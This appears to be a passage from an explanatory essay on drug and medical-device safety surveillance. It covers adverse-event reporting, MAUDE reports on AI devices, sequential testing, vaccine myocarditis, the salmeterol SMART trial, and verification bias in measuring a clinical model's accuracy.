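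The rejected combinations had other possible explanations. Leuprorelin treats prostate cancer in men and endometriosis in women, so an event that is more common in one sex may come from the disease. For another drug, doctors in one country were watching it closely and reported more events of every kind. In other cases, patients in the group often took a second drug known to cause the event.

The invented drug would have failed Sandberg's first test because its event is already disproportionate overall, even though nearly all of the reports come from women. This test is a serious weakness of the method. *Identifying Safety Subgroups at Risk* (Mahaux, Powell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the method could find, in FAERS, 27 subgroup risks that European regulators had discussed. The method found two. Without the requirement that the event not be disproportionate overall, it found 14, but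 the number of alerts in the database rose from about 194,000 to 1.3 million.

That improvement is smaller than it looks, because routine screening would have caught most of the extra drug–event combinations anyway, although reviewers would then have had to notice which patients they came from. Splitting every new signal by sex and age as soon as it appears is probably more practical than reviewing a million alerts.

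The overall requirement can exclude a relevant drug. *Increased risk for aseptic meningitis after amoxicillin or amoxicillin‐clavulanic acid in males* began with a search that flagged the combination drug because its reports were disproportionate in men but not overall. Reports for amoxicillin alone were disproportionate both in men and overall, so the search did not flag it, and it was reviewed only because a person thought to add it.

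Missing information limits such searches. Mahaux and colleagues found the patient's sex in 89% of FAERS reports but age in only 58%. They advise against using spontaneous reports to look for genetic risks because the reports seldom contain genetic data. A search of these reports would not have found the gene variant that raises the risk from carbamazepine, though it might have found the excess of reports from Asian patients.

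### Why reports give no rates

Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. Doctors may not suspect the drug, may think the reaction is already well known, or may not have time to report it.

The number of people who took the drug is often unknown too. Suppose the 18 reports from women on the invented drug are 6% of the real cases, so 300 women had the event. The same 18 reports would then correspond to a risk of 3% if 10,000 women took the drug, or 0.03% if a million did.

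A PRR of 18.6 is also not a relative risk, because its denominator is reports, not patients. If a newspaper story about headaches prompted another 1,000 reports on the invented drug, none of which mentioned the event of interest, the overall PRR would fall from 9.9 to 5.0 even though the drug's danger had not changed. This kind of misreading is common enough that *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) is devoted to it.

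Comparing groups solves some of these problems. If women report all reactions more readily than men, the women's PRR is unaffected, because the extra reports increase both sides of the ratio. But if a warning about the drug mentions women specifically, doctors may start looking for the event in women and not in men. That bias stays in the ratio and can make an early suspicion about a group seem confirmed.

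### Reports on AI devices

Many clinical models are legally medical devices, so US reports on them go to a separate database called MAUDE, which the FDA planned to move into its new system by the end of May 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the move doesn't change what companies must report. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again.

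In *More than algorithms* (2023), an early study of these reports, David Lyell and colleagues analysed 266 events involving machine-learning devices from 2015 to 2021. Most of the events concerned the device itself, especially its input data. Only 7% concerned how people used it, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period, linking 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. That is an average of just over one report per device in 14 years, and most devices had none. In an overlapping set of 691 devices, Lin and colleagues found reports on only 36.

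The reports are highly concentrated. Two types of device, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood sugar meter that works with a phone, account for 63% of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues say that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but this contradicts their table. Four devices can belong to at most four types, and the four most-reported types account for 776 reports, or 82%.

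These two products may not be the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues suggest that their makers may be more diligent about reporting, and nobody knows how often customers used each product. A heart monitoring platform had only two reports, but both were reports of emergency alerts failing to reach the people who were supposed to get them.

Much of the information that an investigator would want is missing, and it is missing more often than in reports on other devices.

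| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

(The counts in the article put the 73% nearer to 65%.)

The categories are not much help either. Companies classed 91% of the reports as malfunctions, 9% as injuries and two as deaths. Both deaths were of people who used the blood sugar meter, but nothing in the reports indicated that the meter was to blame. Some of the meter problems classed as malfunctions were mistakes by users, one of whom had used expired test strips.

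Device makers in general may also be getting worse at reporting. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study which found that incomplete, inaccurate and late reports had led to an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events. If only some companies report fully, those companies will look worse in the database.

### The Reuters investigation

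In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of AI-assisted devices (full text in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, 2026). One of them, TruDi, shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. It had been on sale for about three years when its maker added machine learning in 2021. The FDA had received eight reports about it by then. It received at least 100 more by November 2025, and at least ten people were injured. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

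Reports per year rose roughly ninefold, which suggests a problem but doesn't show that the AI caused it. Use of the system could have grown a lot in that time, and lawsuits tend to encourage more reports. Without the number of operations before and after the change, no one can say how much of the increase remains unexplained. The current owner says there is no credible evidence linking the injuries to the system or its AI.

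Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Only about 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Since the list includes scanners, monitors and other machines with many parts, most reports on "AI devices" may have little to do with AI.

Even a report that clearly describes a model's error can be hard to interpret. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that the device had missed only one of these events, and that problems displaying data had led to some of the other reports. It declined to explain every case in full, so outsiders can't check its conclusion.

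### Why a missed diagnosis seldom produces a report

Spontaneous reports work best for striking events that happen soon after treatment, such as myocarditis in young men after COVID-19 vaccination. A missed diagnosis is usually not striking, and its harm usually takes time to appear. If the model flags nothing on a scan and the radiologist agrees, the patient goes home. When doctors find the disease months later, perhaps at another hospital, they regard it as a new finding.

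A missed diagnosis reaches the FDA only if someone re-examines the old X-ray, sees that the disease was already visible, looks up the model's output and decides that the miss was a fault worth reporting. Suppose someone re-examines the X-ray in one missed case in ten, checks the model's output in a third of those cases and files a report in a tenth of the cases where the output is checked. Then one miss in 300 produces a report. The invented X-ray model misses 301 cases a year, so it would generate about one report a year. Its 35 missed minority cases would generate one every eight or nine years.

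False alarms are much easier to notice, because the radiologist sees the flag and the healthy lung at the same time. The invented model produces 4,900 of them a year. Any complaints would probably be about these false alarms, and a developer who responded by raising the threshold would cause more missed cases.

Some missed diagnoses do reach MAUDE. Babic and colleagues describe a patient whose heart scan analysis came back negative in January 2019. The patient later had serious chest pain, and another scan showed that the first result was wrong. In this case, the error came to light because the patient got worse and doctors repeated the test. (The company traced it to a human analyst, not to the software.)

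Malfunctions are also hard to define. A model with a sensitivity of 0.86 is expected to miss 14 of every 100 cases, so one miss is not a failure to perform as intended. Similarly, Babic and colleagues note that a device has not necessarily malfunctioned if it gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease that turns out to be absent. If only 30 of 100 patients given an 80% chance have the disease, something has clearly gone wrong, but no single patient's record shows it.

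A higher error rate in a subgroup is even harder to notice. A radiologist who reads 5,000 X-rays a year with the invented model sees only about five minority patients with the condition. The model would miss an average of 1.75 of them a year, compared with 0.7 if it worked as well for them as for everyone else. No one would notice a pattern from about one extra miss a year, even if the radiologist learned of every miss.

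### Pooling reports on a model

Pooling reports could help in principle. If 100 hospital groups used the hypothetical model and reported at the same rate, they would file about 100 reports a year. Around 12 would concern minority patients, compared with five if the model worked equally well for everyone, and that difference is large enough to investigate.

However, this assumes that missed cases come to light equally often in both groups. If minority patients have less access to care, and their missed cases come to light half as often, they would account for about six of 94 reports, almost exactly their share of the patients. The reports would then hide the fact that the system misses their cases more often, because poorer access to care would keep many of those cases from being reported.

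Because hospitals can log every use of a model, they can calculate reports per 1,000 images in each group instead of relying on disproportionality. But they still can't tell from this rate how many errors went unreported.

### The example of pulse oximeters

Pulse oximeters don't need machine learning, but the history of this older technology shows how long errors affecting one subgroup of patients can go unnoticed. An oximeter clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and many oximeters give readings that are too high in people with darker skin, so a patient who needs oxygen may appear not to need it.

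Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin reported larger oximeter errors in Black patients on ventilators in 1990, and laboratory studies in the 2000s confirmed the problem. It drew wide attention only in December 2020, when Michael Sjoding and colleagues published a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used hospital records to find patients whose oximeter reading and arterial blood test were taken within ten minutes of each other. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, which looks fairly safe, the blood test showed an oxygen level below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. The FDA warned about the devices' limits two months later.

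The delay occurred even though hospitals had by then used oximeters on enormous numbers of patients. A doctor could not tell from a reading of 94% whether it was correct. Even when a blood test exposed an error, the doctor had no reason to suspect a pattern. Someone who compared oximeter readings with blood tests would expect to find about one serious error in ten pairs of results from Black patients, and fewer than one in ten pairs from White patients.

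The evidence was in the records because doctors order arterial blood tests for reasons other than checking oximeters. Patients who have these tests tend to be sicker than most, so the percentages may not apply to everyone who wears an oximeter. But the comparison did not require anyone to suspect or report a faulty reading in a particular patient.

### What a report on a model should contain

When someone notices an error, a good report can make the error much easier to explain. Balendran and colleagues suggest that reports on models cover the patient and the error, as well as the software version, hardware, data processing, connected systems and working conditions. The table below matches their suggestions to the parts of a drug report and adds a few items of its own, such as the threshold and the reference diagnosis.

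| Report on a drug | Report on a model | What it could help to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Name and batch number | Name, version and threshold | An error that began with an update |
| Dose and dates | Time of use, original input and output | Whether the error happens again with the same input |
| Other medicines | Scanner, preprocessing and other connected software | A damaged or wrongly converted image |
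| Description of the reaction | The error, and the reference diagnosis and its source | Whether the model was really wrong |
| Treatment and outcome | What the clinician saw and did, and what happened to the patient | Whether the display or workflow contributed |
| Patient's age, sex and health | The same, plus membership of any monitored subgroup | Whether errors cluster in a group |

The preprocessing row would have mattered in Toronto, where the kidney model failed because the new images were in a different file format. If investigators had been told only that the model wrongly flagged a healthy kidney, they would have looked at the patient. With the original file attached to the report, they could have rerun the model on it, changing one thing at a time.

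Software could fill in much of this form from its own log, including the version, time, input and output. The clinician would need to add only the correct diagnosis and a brief description of what happened. This would probably increase reporting more than any appeal to professional duty, since a busy radiologist is unlikely to look up the version number of a preprocessing tool.

Where to send the reports is less clear. Balendran and colleagues suggest public software platforms such as GitHub for information that isn't sensitive and private databases for the rest. A public platform would suit reports of faults in the code, but many useful reports would include an X-ray or part of a patient's history. Removing these details protects the patient but often makes the error impossible to reproduce. A private database that only a few investigators can access seems a better default.

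### Whether better forms would be enough

Better forms would fix only some of these problems. MAUDE already has a field for an event's location, but it held no useful information in any of the 943 reports. Sometimes the company tried to find out more and couldn't. The maker of the blood sugar meter recorded that one user had refused to help investigate and that, in another case, repeated attempts to reach the user had failed. Automatic logging would help with the technical fields, but it can't supply a diagnosis if no one has made one.

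People also stop using a bad tool without complaining. Babic and colleagues imagine emergency doctors who find a triage system useless and ignore it. The doctors don't think of this as a malfunction, so neither the maker nor the regulator hears about it. A log of how often clinicians override or dismiss the output could reveal this problem better than a reporting form.

Babic and colleagues therefore propose that manufacturers send regulators an update every three months, whether or not anyone has complained. Each update would describe major changes in the training data or conditions of use, include checks of whether the device treats similar patients alike, and give results by demographic and socioeconomic group. For the invented X-ray model, one quarterly table of sensitivity by subgroup would be more useful than decades of spontaneous reports. But the manufacturer could fill it in only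 if hospitals told it which patients turned out to have the disease, including those the model had not flagged.

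## Following drugs through health records and later trials

Drug regulators also need to learn about patients whom nobody reported. They use active surveillance, which means searching the health records of a defined population for harm without waiting for anyone to suspect it. When records can't settle a question, regulators can ask a company to run a new randomised trial of a drug already on sale, which would be a phase IV trial.

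### One query, many databases

The two main American systems are the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run with a group of health-care organisations since 1990, and Sentinel, which the FDA funds. *Distributed Regression Analysis Application in Large Distributed Data Networks* describes Sentinel as a network of 18 health plans and care systems. The partners keep their own records.

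1. Each partner converts its records to a common data model, so that a prescription or a diagnosis has the same format everywhere.
2. A coordinating centre writes one program. It might count hospital stays for bleeding within 30 days of a first prescription, by age and sex.
3. Every partner runs the program on its own computers.
4. The partners return counts or other summaries, which the centre combines.

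Fifteen partners in Sentinel's pilot followed this procedure for *Use of Antidiabetic drugs during pregnancy among U.S. women with Livebirth deliveries*. By July 2014, the pilot's database covered more than 178 million people.

Health records supply a denominator, a comparison group and enough facts about each patient to make the comparison fair, all of which reports lack. The 18 reports from women on the invented drug in the previous section could have meant a risk of 3% or of 0.03%. Suppose the partners' records show 60 cases among 20,000 women who took the drug and 12 among 20,000 similar women who took another drug for the same condition. The risk is then 0.30% with the first drug and 0.06% with the second, a difference of 24 cases per 10,000 women.

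The records also have gaps. Insurance claims cover what insurers pay for, and *Developing a Standardized and Reusable Method to Link Distributed Health Plan Databases* explains that systems such as Sentinel often miss deaths or their causes. A drug that causes sudden death at home could go undetected unless researchers link the records to a national death register.

### Testing the count every week

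A system that updates its data weekly can test for harm weekly, but each test adds another chance of a false alarm. A sequential test allows for this by setting a stricter limit. The maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT) is the usual choice for counts of events.

Let m be the number of events that researchers expect if the product is harmless, and c the number that they observe. The test compares two explanations of c. One is that the true risk is as expected. The other is that it is c/m times as high, the multiple that fits the data best. The statistic is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable c is under the second explanation. When c is larger than m, it equals

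m − c + c ln(c/m)

and when c is smaller, it is zero. With 10 events against 4 expected, the result is 4 − 10 + 10 ln(2.5), or about 3.16, so ten events are about 24 times as probable under the second explanation.

Researchers compare the statistic with a limit set before surveillance begins. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives exact limits that keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. If the surveillance is to run until 10 events are expected, the limit is 3.47. Ten events when only 4 were expected would not trigger a signal, although chance alone would produce 10 or more less than 1% of the time in a single test. An eleventh event at that point would raise the statistic to 4.13 and trigger a signal.

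The standard version can also signal after a single event, if that event comes early enough. Kulldorff and Silva show that requiring a minimum number of events works better, and suggest three to six. With a minimum of four, the limit drops to 2.92, and 10 events against an expected 4 would be enough to signal. Giving up the earliest alarms makes the test more sensitive later, and for most real increases in risk it also shortens the average wait for a signal.

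Detecting a small increase in risk still takes a long time. If a product doubles the risk, the standard test has a 69% chance of detecting the increase by the time 10 events are expected. For a 50% increase, the chance is only 28%, and raising it to 80% takes 50 expected events. A subgroup that accounts for 5% of the expected events needs 20 times as long as the whole population to reach that number.

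Testing only the whole population can hide a problem in a subgroup. Suppose the 10 events against an expected 4 all occurred in one subgroup, while everyone else had 96 events, exactly as expected. The total is then 106 events against an expected 100, and the same six extra events give a statistic of 0.18, far below any limit.

The test also depends on an accurate value of m. Researchers often take m from the rate of the event before the product was introduced, as in the monthly tests in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*. When the Vaccine Safety Datalink's team first tried sequential testing, an old whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although earlier trials had shown the reverse. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes the result mostly to better data collection over time, which made seizures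 seem to become more common. Records can also change after researchers have tested them, which interferes with the calculation of the limit. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* addresses this problem.

### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

Myocarditis, or inflammation of the heart muscle, was one of the first harms that researchers linked to the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna mRNA vaccines, and it mainly affected young men. Israel's health ministry found 136 definite or probable cases after the second Pfizer dose among about 5.1 million people vaccinated by the end of May 2021. Of those patients, 91% were male and 76% were under 30, according to *Rare Heterogeneous Adverse Events Associated with mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccines*.

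American reports showed the same pattern. Oster, Shay and colleagues (2022), in *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*, checked 1,991 reports from the first nine months of vaccination and accepted 1,626 as myocarditis. Spontaneous reports don't usually give rates, but these could because the CDC knew how many doses people had received, by age and sex. The researchers took the expected rates from insurance claims for 2017 to 2019.

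| Group | Cases reported within 7 days, per million second Pfizer doses | Cases expected in 7 days, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Males 12–15 | 70.7 | 0.5 |
| Males 16–17 | 105.9 | 1.3 |
| Males 18–24 | 52.4 | 1.8 |
| Males 30–39 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Males 50–64 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Females 16–17 | 11.0 | 0.4 |

Over all 354 million doses, there were on average fewer than 5 reported cases of myocarditis per million, but the rate was more than 20 times as high in boys of 16 and 17. Girls of that age had about 26 times as many cases as expected, but myocarditis is so rare in girls that this came to about 10 extra cases per million doses.

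These reports were spontaneous, and publicity about young men could have inflated their share of the reports, so researchers had to confirm the pattern in records that cover everyone.

*Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (2021) describes how the Vaccine Safety Datalink checked 23 serious outcomes every week in 10.2 million members of eight health plans. The main comparison was between people 1 to 21 days after a dose and people 22 to 42 days after one, on the same calendar date, rather than with unvaccinated people, who may differ from vaccinated people in many ways. If a man vaccinated on 30 May developed myocarditis on 3 June, his comparators were people of the same age group, sex, ethnicity and site who were vaccinated around 3 May. Using the same date matters in a pandemic because infection can also cause myocarditis.

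The results below come from Klein's *Rapid Cycle Analysis to Monitor the Safety of COVID-19 Vaccines* and use data up to 21 August 2021. The rate ratio is the rate in the days soon after vaccination divided by the rate in the later comparison days.

| Patients | Days after a dose | Cases | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 12 and over | 1–21 | 115 | 1.57 |
| Ages 12–39, confirmed cases | 0–21 | 51 | 5.63 (2.31 to 16.4) |
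| Ages 12–39, confirmed cases | 0–7 | 44 | 15.55 (6.07 to 47.2) |

The weekly test's p-value for the whole population was 0.010, above the sequential limit of 0.0048, so anyone relying on that test in August 2021 would have concluded that there was no signal. In people under 40, however, the excess was clear, at 8.6 extra cases per million doses in the first week. Age doesn't explain the whole difference, since the younger group's figures also use confirmed cases and, in the last row, a shorter period. But when both analyses used a period of about three weeks, the ratio was still more than three times as high in the younger group.

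Doctors had also reviewed the patients' charts, and in the 12-to-39 group they confirmed 78 of 100 possible cases. A search based on diagnosis codes alone would have included the other 22, which were not new myocarditis or pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) after vaccination.

European records strengthened the evidence that Moderna's vaccine carried a higher risk of myocarditis than Pfizer's. *Myocarditis associated with COVID-19 vaccination* reports that among people under 30, French records showed 26 extra cases per million after a second dose of Pfizer's vaccine and 130 after Moderna's. Nordic records showed 57 and 190. The American data also showed a higher rate for Moderna's vaccine, but the gap was smaller.

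Official advice changed before most of this confirmation arrived. *COVID-19 Vaccine Safety in Adolescents Aged 12–17 Years* records that on 23 June 2021 the CDC's vaccine advisers reviewed the evidence and recommended continued vaccination for everyone aged 12 and over. Two days later the FDA added a warning about myocarditis to both vaccines' fact sheets. *COVID-19 Vaccination and the Rate of Immune and Autoimmune Adverse Events* gives the figures behind such decisions for males aged 12 to 29: about 41 myocarditis cases per million second doses, against 560 hospital stays and six deaths from COVID-19 that a million vaccinations would prevent. The comparison clearly favours vaccination, but it puts boys of 16 and men of 29 in the same group, and the benefit depended on how much virus was circulating.

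Later advice was more specific. In October 2021 Finland stopped offering Moderna's vaccine to men under 30, and Sweden stopped offering it to anyone born after 1990. In February 2022 the CDC said that a gap of eight weeks between doses might be best for some people, especially males aged 12 to 39. Because regulators knew who was at risk, they could change the product or the schedule only for that group.

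### Salmeterol and the SMART trial

Salmeterol is an inhaled asthma drug, one of the long-acting beta-agonists, that relaxes the muscles around the airways for about 12 hours. Unlike inhaled steroids, it does not treat the inflammation that causes asthma. The FDA approved it in 1994. In a British trial from around that time, slightly more patients died of asthma on salmeterol than on a shorter-acting drug, but chance could explain the difference.

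The maker, GlaxoSmithKline, began a large American trial, known as SMART, in 1996 to find out. *The Salmeterol Multicenter Asthma Research Trial* (Nelson, Weiss and colleagues, 2006) reports the results. Researchers randomly assigned 26,355 people with asthma to 28 weeks of salmeterol or placebo on top of their usual treatment. Participants saw a doctor once and then answered a phone call every four weeks. The main outcome was death from a respiratory cause or an attack that required a ventilator.

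| Outcome | Salmeterol | Placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Respiratory death or ventilator* | | | |
| All participants | 50 | 36 | 1.40 (0.91 to 2.14) |
| White | 29 | 28 | 1.05 (0.62 to 1.76) |
| African American | 20 | 5 | 4.10 (1.54 to 10.90) |
| *Death from asthma* | | | |
| All participants | 13 | 3 | 4.37 (1.25 to 15.34) |
| White | 6 | 1 | 5.82 (0.70 to 48.37) |
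| African American | 7 | 1 | 7.26 (0.89 to 58.94) |

African Americans made up 18% of the participants and had 20 of the 50 main events on salmeterol. The results at a planned interim analysis did not meet the trial's criteria for stopping, but GlaxoSmithKline stopped the trial because of the findings in African Americans and difficulty recruiting. By then, the researchers had revised the target to 60,000 people and 238 main events, and had recorded 86 of those events.

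In 2003 the prescribing information gained a boxed warning about asthma deaths. The warning, as GlaxoSmithKline sent it to doctors, included the statement that "the risk may be greater in African-American patients compared to Caucasians".

### Had SMART found a real difference between groups?

Nelson and colleagues report no interaction test, but their figures are enough to calculate one. For the main outcome, z = 2.4 and p ≈ 0.016, so the relative risks of 4.10 and 1.05 differ by more than chance would usually produce. For deaths from asthma, p ≈ 0.9, which is no evidence of a difference.

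There are good reasons to discount the first result. The researchers chose the comparison by race after they had seen the interim data. They also split the participants by steroid use and by method of recruitment, and looked at seven outcomes each time. Correcting for just four comparisons would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, which the result would not meet. Trials stopped because of a striking result also tend to overestimate the effect.

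The placebo results are also suspicious. African American participants had more severe asthma at the start than white participants. Of the African American participants, 8% had once needed a breathing tube, against 4% of white participants, and they were nearly twice as likely to have visited an emergency department in the past year. They should have had a higher rate of main events on placebo, but their rate was lower (5 in 2,319 against 28 in 9,361). At the same rate as white participants, they would have had about seven events, and with their more severe asthma perhaps ten or more. With ten, the relative risk would have been about 2 instead of 4.

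FDA's *Prescribing Information SEREVENT DISKUS*, as revised in 2006, instead reports that the relative risks of death were similar in African American and white patients, but the number of extra deaths was not. It estimates 27 extra deaths per 10,000 African American patients treated for 28 weeks and 6 per 10,000 white patients. A drug that multiplies everyone's risk by the same amount does the most harm to those whose risk was already highest. Salmeterol could therefore be more dangerous for African Americans without acting differently in them. But these estimates are very rough because they rest on eight deaths in one group and seven in the other. The new boxed warning no longer mentioned race.

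Even if the difference were real, its cause would be uncertain. Steroid use is one possible explanation, since 49% of white participants and 38% of African Americans were using an inhaled steroid when they joined. The main outcome by steroid use was as follows.

| Participants | Salmeterol | Placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, using a steroid | 13 | 15 | 0.88 (0.42 to 1.84) |
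| White, not using one | 16 | 13 | 1.25 (0.60 to 2.60) |
| African American, using a steroid | 9 | 3 | 3.02 (0.82 to 11.1) |
| African American, not using one | 11 | 2 | 5.61 (1.25 to 25.3) |

In both groups the risk looks higher without a steroid, but the confidence intervals are far too wide to establish that. Steroid use also doesn't seem to explain the whole gap between the groups, although the trial recorded it only at the start, so we can't tell who kept taking it. Nelson and colleagues also mention genes, delays in seeking care and chance. SMART gave good evidence that salmeterol added to usual care could kill. Its evidence that African Americans were more susceptible was suggestive at best, but I would not call the early warning a mistake, because waiting for proof would have meant more deaths.

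### The trials the FDA required

In 2011 the FDA ordered the makers of long-acting beta-agonists to test whether the drugs are dangerous when patients take them with an inhaled steroid. The FDA (2017) reviewed four such trials, which compared combination inhalers with a steroid alone in 41,297 patients over six months. Each trial had to rule out a set increase in serious asthma events, meaning hospital stays, intubations and deaths, and all four did. The limit was a 2.7-fold increase for the trial in children aged 4 to 11 and a doubling for each of the other three.

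In a pooled analysis of the three trials in adults and adolescents, 116 patients on the combination and 105 on a steroid alone had serious events, a hazard ratio of 1.10 (0.85 to 1.44). The result for African Americans was consistent with the overall result. Patients on the combination had fewer asthma attacks. In December 2017 the FDA removed the boxed warning from combination inhalers. It kept the warning for salmeterol alone, and the 2022 version of GSK's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* rules out using salmeterol for asthma without a steroid.

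These trials did not refute SMART, because everyone in them received a steroid. They also provide little evidence about deaths, since nearly all the events were hospital stays. The only two deaths were both in the combination group. Martinez (2016), in *Highest risk patients excluded*, noted that one of the trials left out people with a history of life-threatening or unstable asthma, and he advised doctors to keep the old precautions for them. The question about African Americans taking salmeterol alone was never answered, but it lost most of its practical importance once the prescribing information included an instruction for everyone with asthma to take a steroid as well.

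### Confounding by indication

Health records had not revealed the danger that SMART found. Nelson and colleagues cite several earlier observational studies that found no excess of serious outcomes among patients taking salmeterol. In the largest case-control study among them, which compared patients who died of asthma with similar patients who did not, recent use of the drug barely changed the odds of death (odds ratio 1.05).

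Studies of this kind are vulnerable to confounding by indication, which arises when the reason for prescribing a drug also affects the outcome. For example, if doctors give a new inhaler mostly to patients with severe asthma, it can appear to increase hospital stays even if it has no effect on them.

| Asthma | Users | Hospital stays | Non-users | Hospital stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1,500 | 75 (5%) | 500 | 25 (5%) |
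| Mild | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 7,000 | 70 (1%) |
| All | 2,500 | 85 (3.4%) | 7,500 | 95 (1.3%) |

The inhaler seems to multiply the risk by 2.7, although it does not change the risk for patients with either severe or mild asthma. The bias can also make a harmful drug look safe, for example if doctors who prescribe a new drug also follow their patients more closely. The bias can even create a false difference between subgroups. If doctors reserve the inhaler for severe cases in one group but prescribe it regardless of severity in another, it will look dangerous only in the first.

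Researchers can reduce the bias through the design of the study:

- **Compare two drugs for the same condition.** *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants*, a 2026 Sentinel study, compares drugs that prevent clots in people with the same heart rhythm disorder. All of them had a reason to take such a drug.
- **Match patients on what the records show.** A propensity score is the estimated probability that a patient with certain recorded features would receive the drug. Comparing users and non-users with similar scores balances those features, but not the ones that nobody recorded.
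- **Compare each patient with himself or herself.** *Adverse events following first and second dose COVID-19 vaccination in England* compared the days around vaccination with other periods in the same person's life, so fixed traits such as genes cancel out. Medical visits for the events of interest fell by 7% in the week after a first Pfizer dose. The vaccine probably didn't prevent them. People who feel ill tend to postpone vaccination, and this design can't remove that bias.
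- **Test outcomes that the drug can't cause.** If users also break more bones on a drug that has nothing to do with bones, the two groups were probably different from the start.

Random assignment accounts for both recorded and unrecorded differences between groups, which is why the FDA asked for trials of the asthma inhalers. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* notes that weekly surveillance, by contrast, usually controls confounding only to a limited extent, and recommends a large cohort study afterwards. Teams often skip this follow-up study. Of the 18 rapid vaccine analyses reviewed in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, two-thirds stopped at detecting signals.

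### What the records must contain

All these methods require knowing whether each patient received the product, whether the harm occurred, and which group the patient belongs to. A vaccination at a stadium appears in a health plan's records only if somebody reports it to the plan, and a prescription doesn't prove that the patient took the drug. Diagnosis codes can be wrong, as the chart reviews for myocarditis showed.

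Group is often the weakest of the three. Oster and colleagues could calculate rates by age and sex but not by race or ethnicity, because that information was missing from too many reports. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines*, which tested for 15 health outcomes in American children every month, excluded race and ethnicity for the same reason. If the risk of myocarditis had varied by ethnicity as much as it did by age, neither analysis could have detected it.

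The hospital's log records every use of the hypothetical X-ray model, and patient files supply age, sex and whatever else the hospital collects. Outcomes are harder to record. All 56 confirmed myocarditis patients in Klein's three-week analysis had chest pain or discomfort, which gave them a reason to see a doctor who could record the diagnosis. Patients whose disease the model missed often have no such reason, so they appear healthy in the records.

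## Establishing the correct answer once a model is in use

Even a hospital that logs every output of a model needs reference diagnoses from another source to measure the model's accuracy. These diagnoses may arrive late, take up a specialist's time or exist only for the patients whom the model flagged.

Checking only flagged patients is especially misleading. The hypothetical X-ray model flags 310 minority patients a year. Suppose the hospital gives each of them a CT scan, which confirms the disease in 65. The other 4,690 go home, although 35 of them have the disease. If nobody examines those 4,690 again, the model appears to have found every case, and its measured sensitivity is 1.00 instead of 0.65.

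In reality some missed cases come to light, but this can also distort the comparison between groups.

| Missed cases that come to light | Measured sensitivity, most patients | Measured sensitivity, minority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 10% in both groups | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 30% of most patients' cases, 10% of the minority's | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The gap disappears in the last row, as it could in pooled reports. Statisticians call this distortion verification bias. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, trace descriptions of it back to 1983. The usual correction is to weight each case that comes to light by the inverse of its chance of doing so. If a missed case had a 10% chance of coming to light and did, it counts as ten. But a hospital rarely knows that chance unless it chose which patients to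 check.

### Looking for missed cases

| Method | Cost or delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit of unflagged patients | Many hours of specialists' time | Little, if the specialist's answer is right, but a wide margin of error |
| Audit weighted towards uncertain cases | The same, for more cases found | Overstates misses unless analysts undo the weighting |
| Linkage to later diagnoses | Months or years | Misses patients who leave or seldom see a doctor |
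| Proxy measure | Little | The proxy may differ from the real outcome, and more so in some groups |

In a random audit, a specialist might re-read 500 of the 4,690 unflagged minority images and find about four missed cases. The hospital would then estimate that the model missed about 38 minority cases in the year and that its sensitivity was 0.63, which is close to the true value. But with only four cases found, the number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 96, and the sensitivity anywhere from 0.87 down to 0.40. At three minutes an image, the audit would take 25 hours of a specialist's time and still not establish that the model does worse for the minority.

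The specialist shouldn't see the model's output. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, mention a project to update a delirium model in which the people assessing patients for delirium couldn't be shown the predictions, because these might have swayed them. Even without seeing the output, a specialist who re-reads an X-ray may miss the same faint shadow as the first radiologist. CT scans would settle more cases but expose hundreds of healthy people to radiation.

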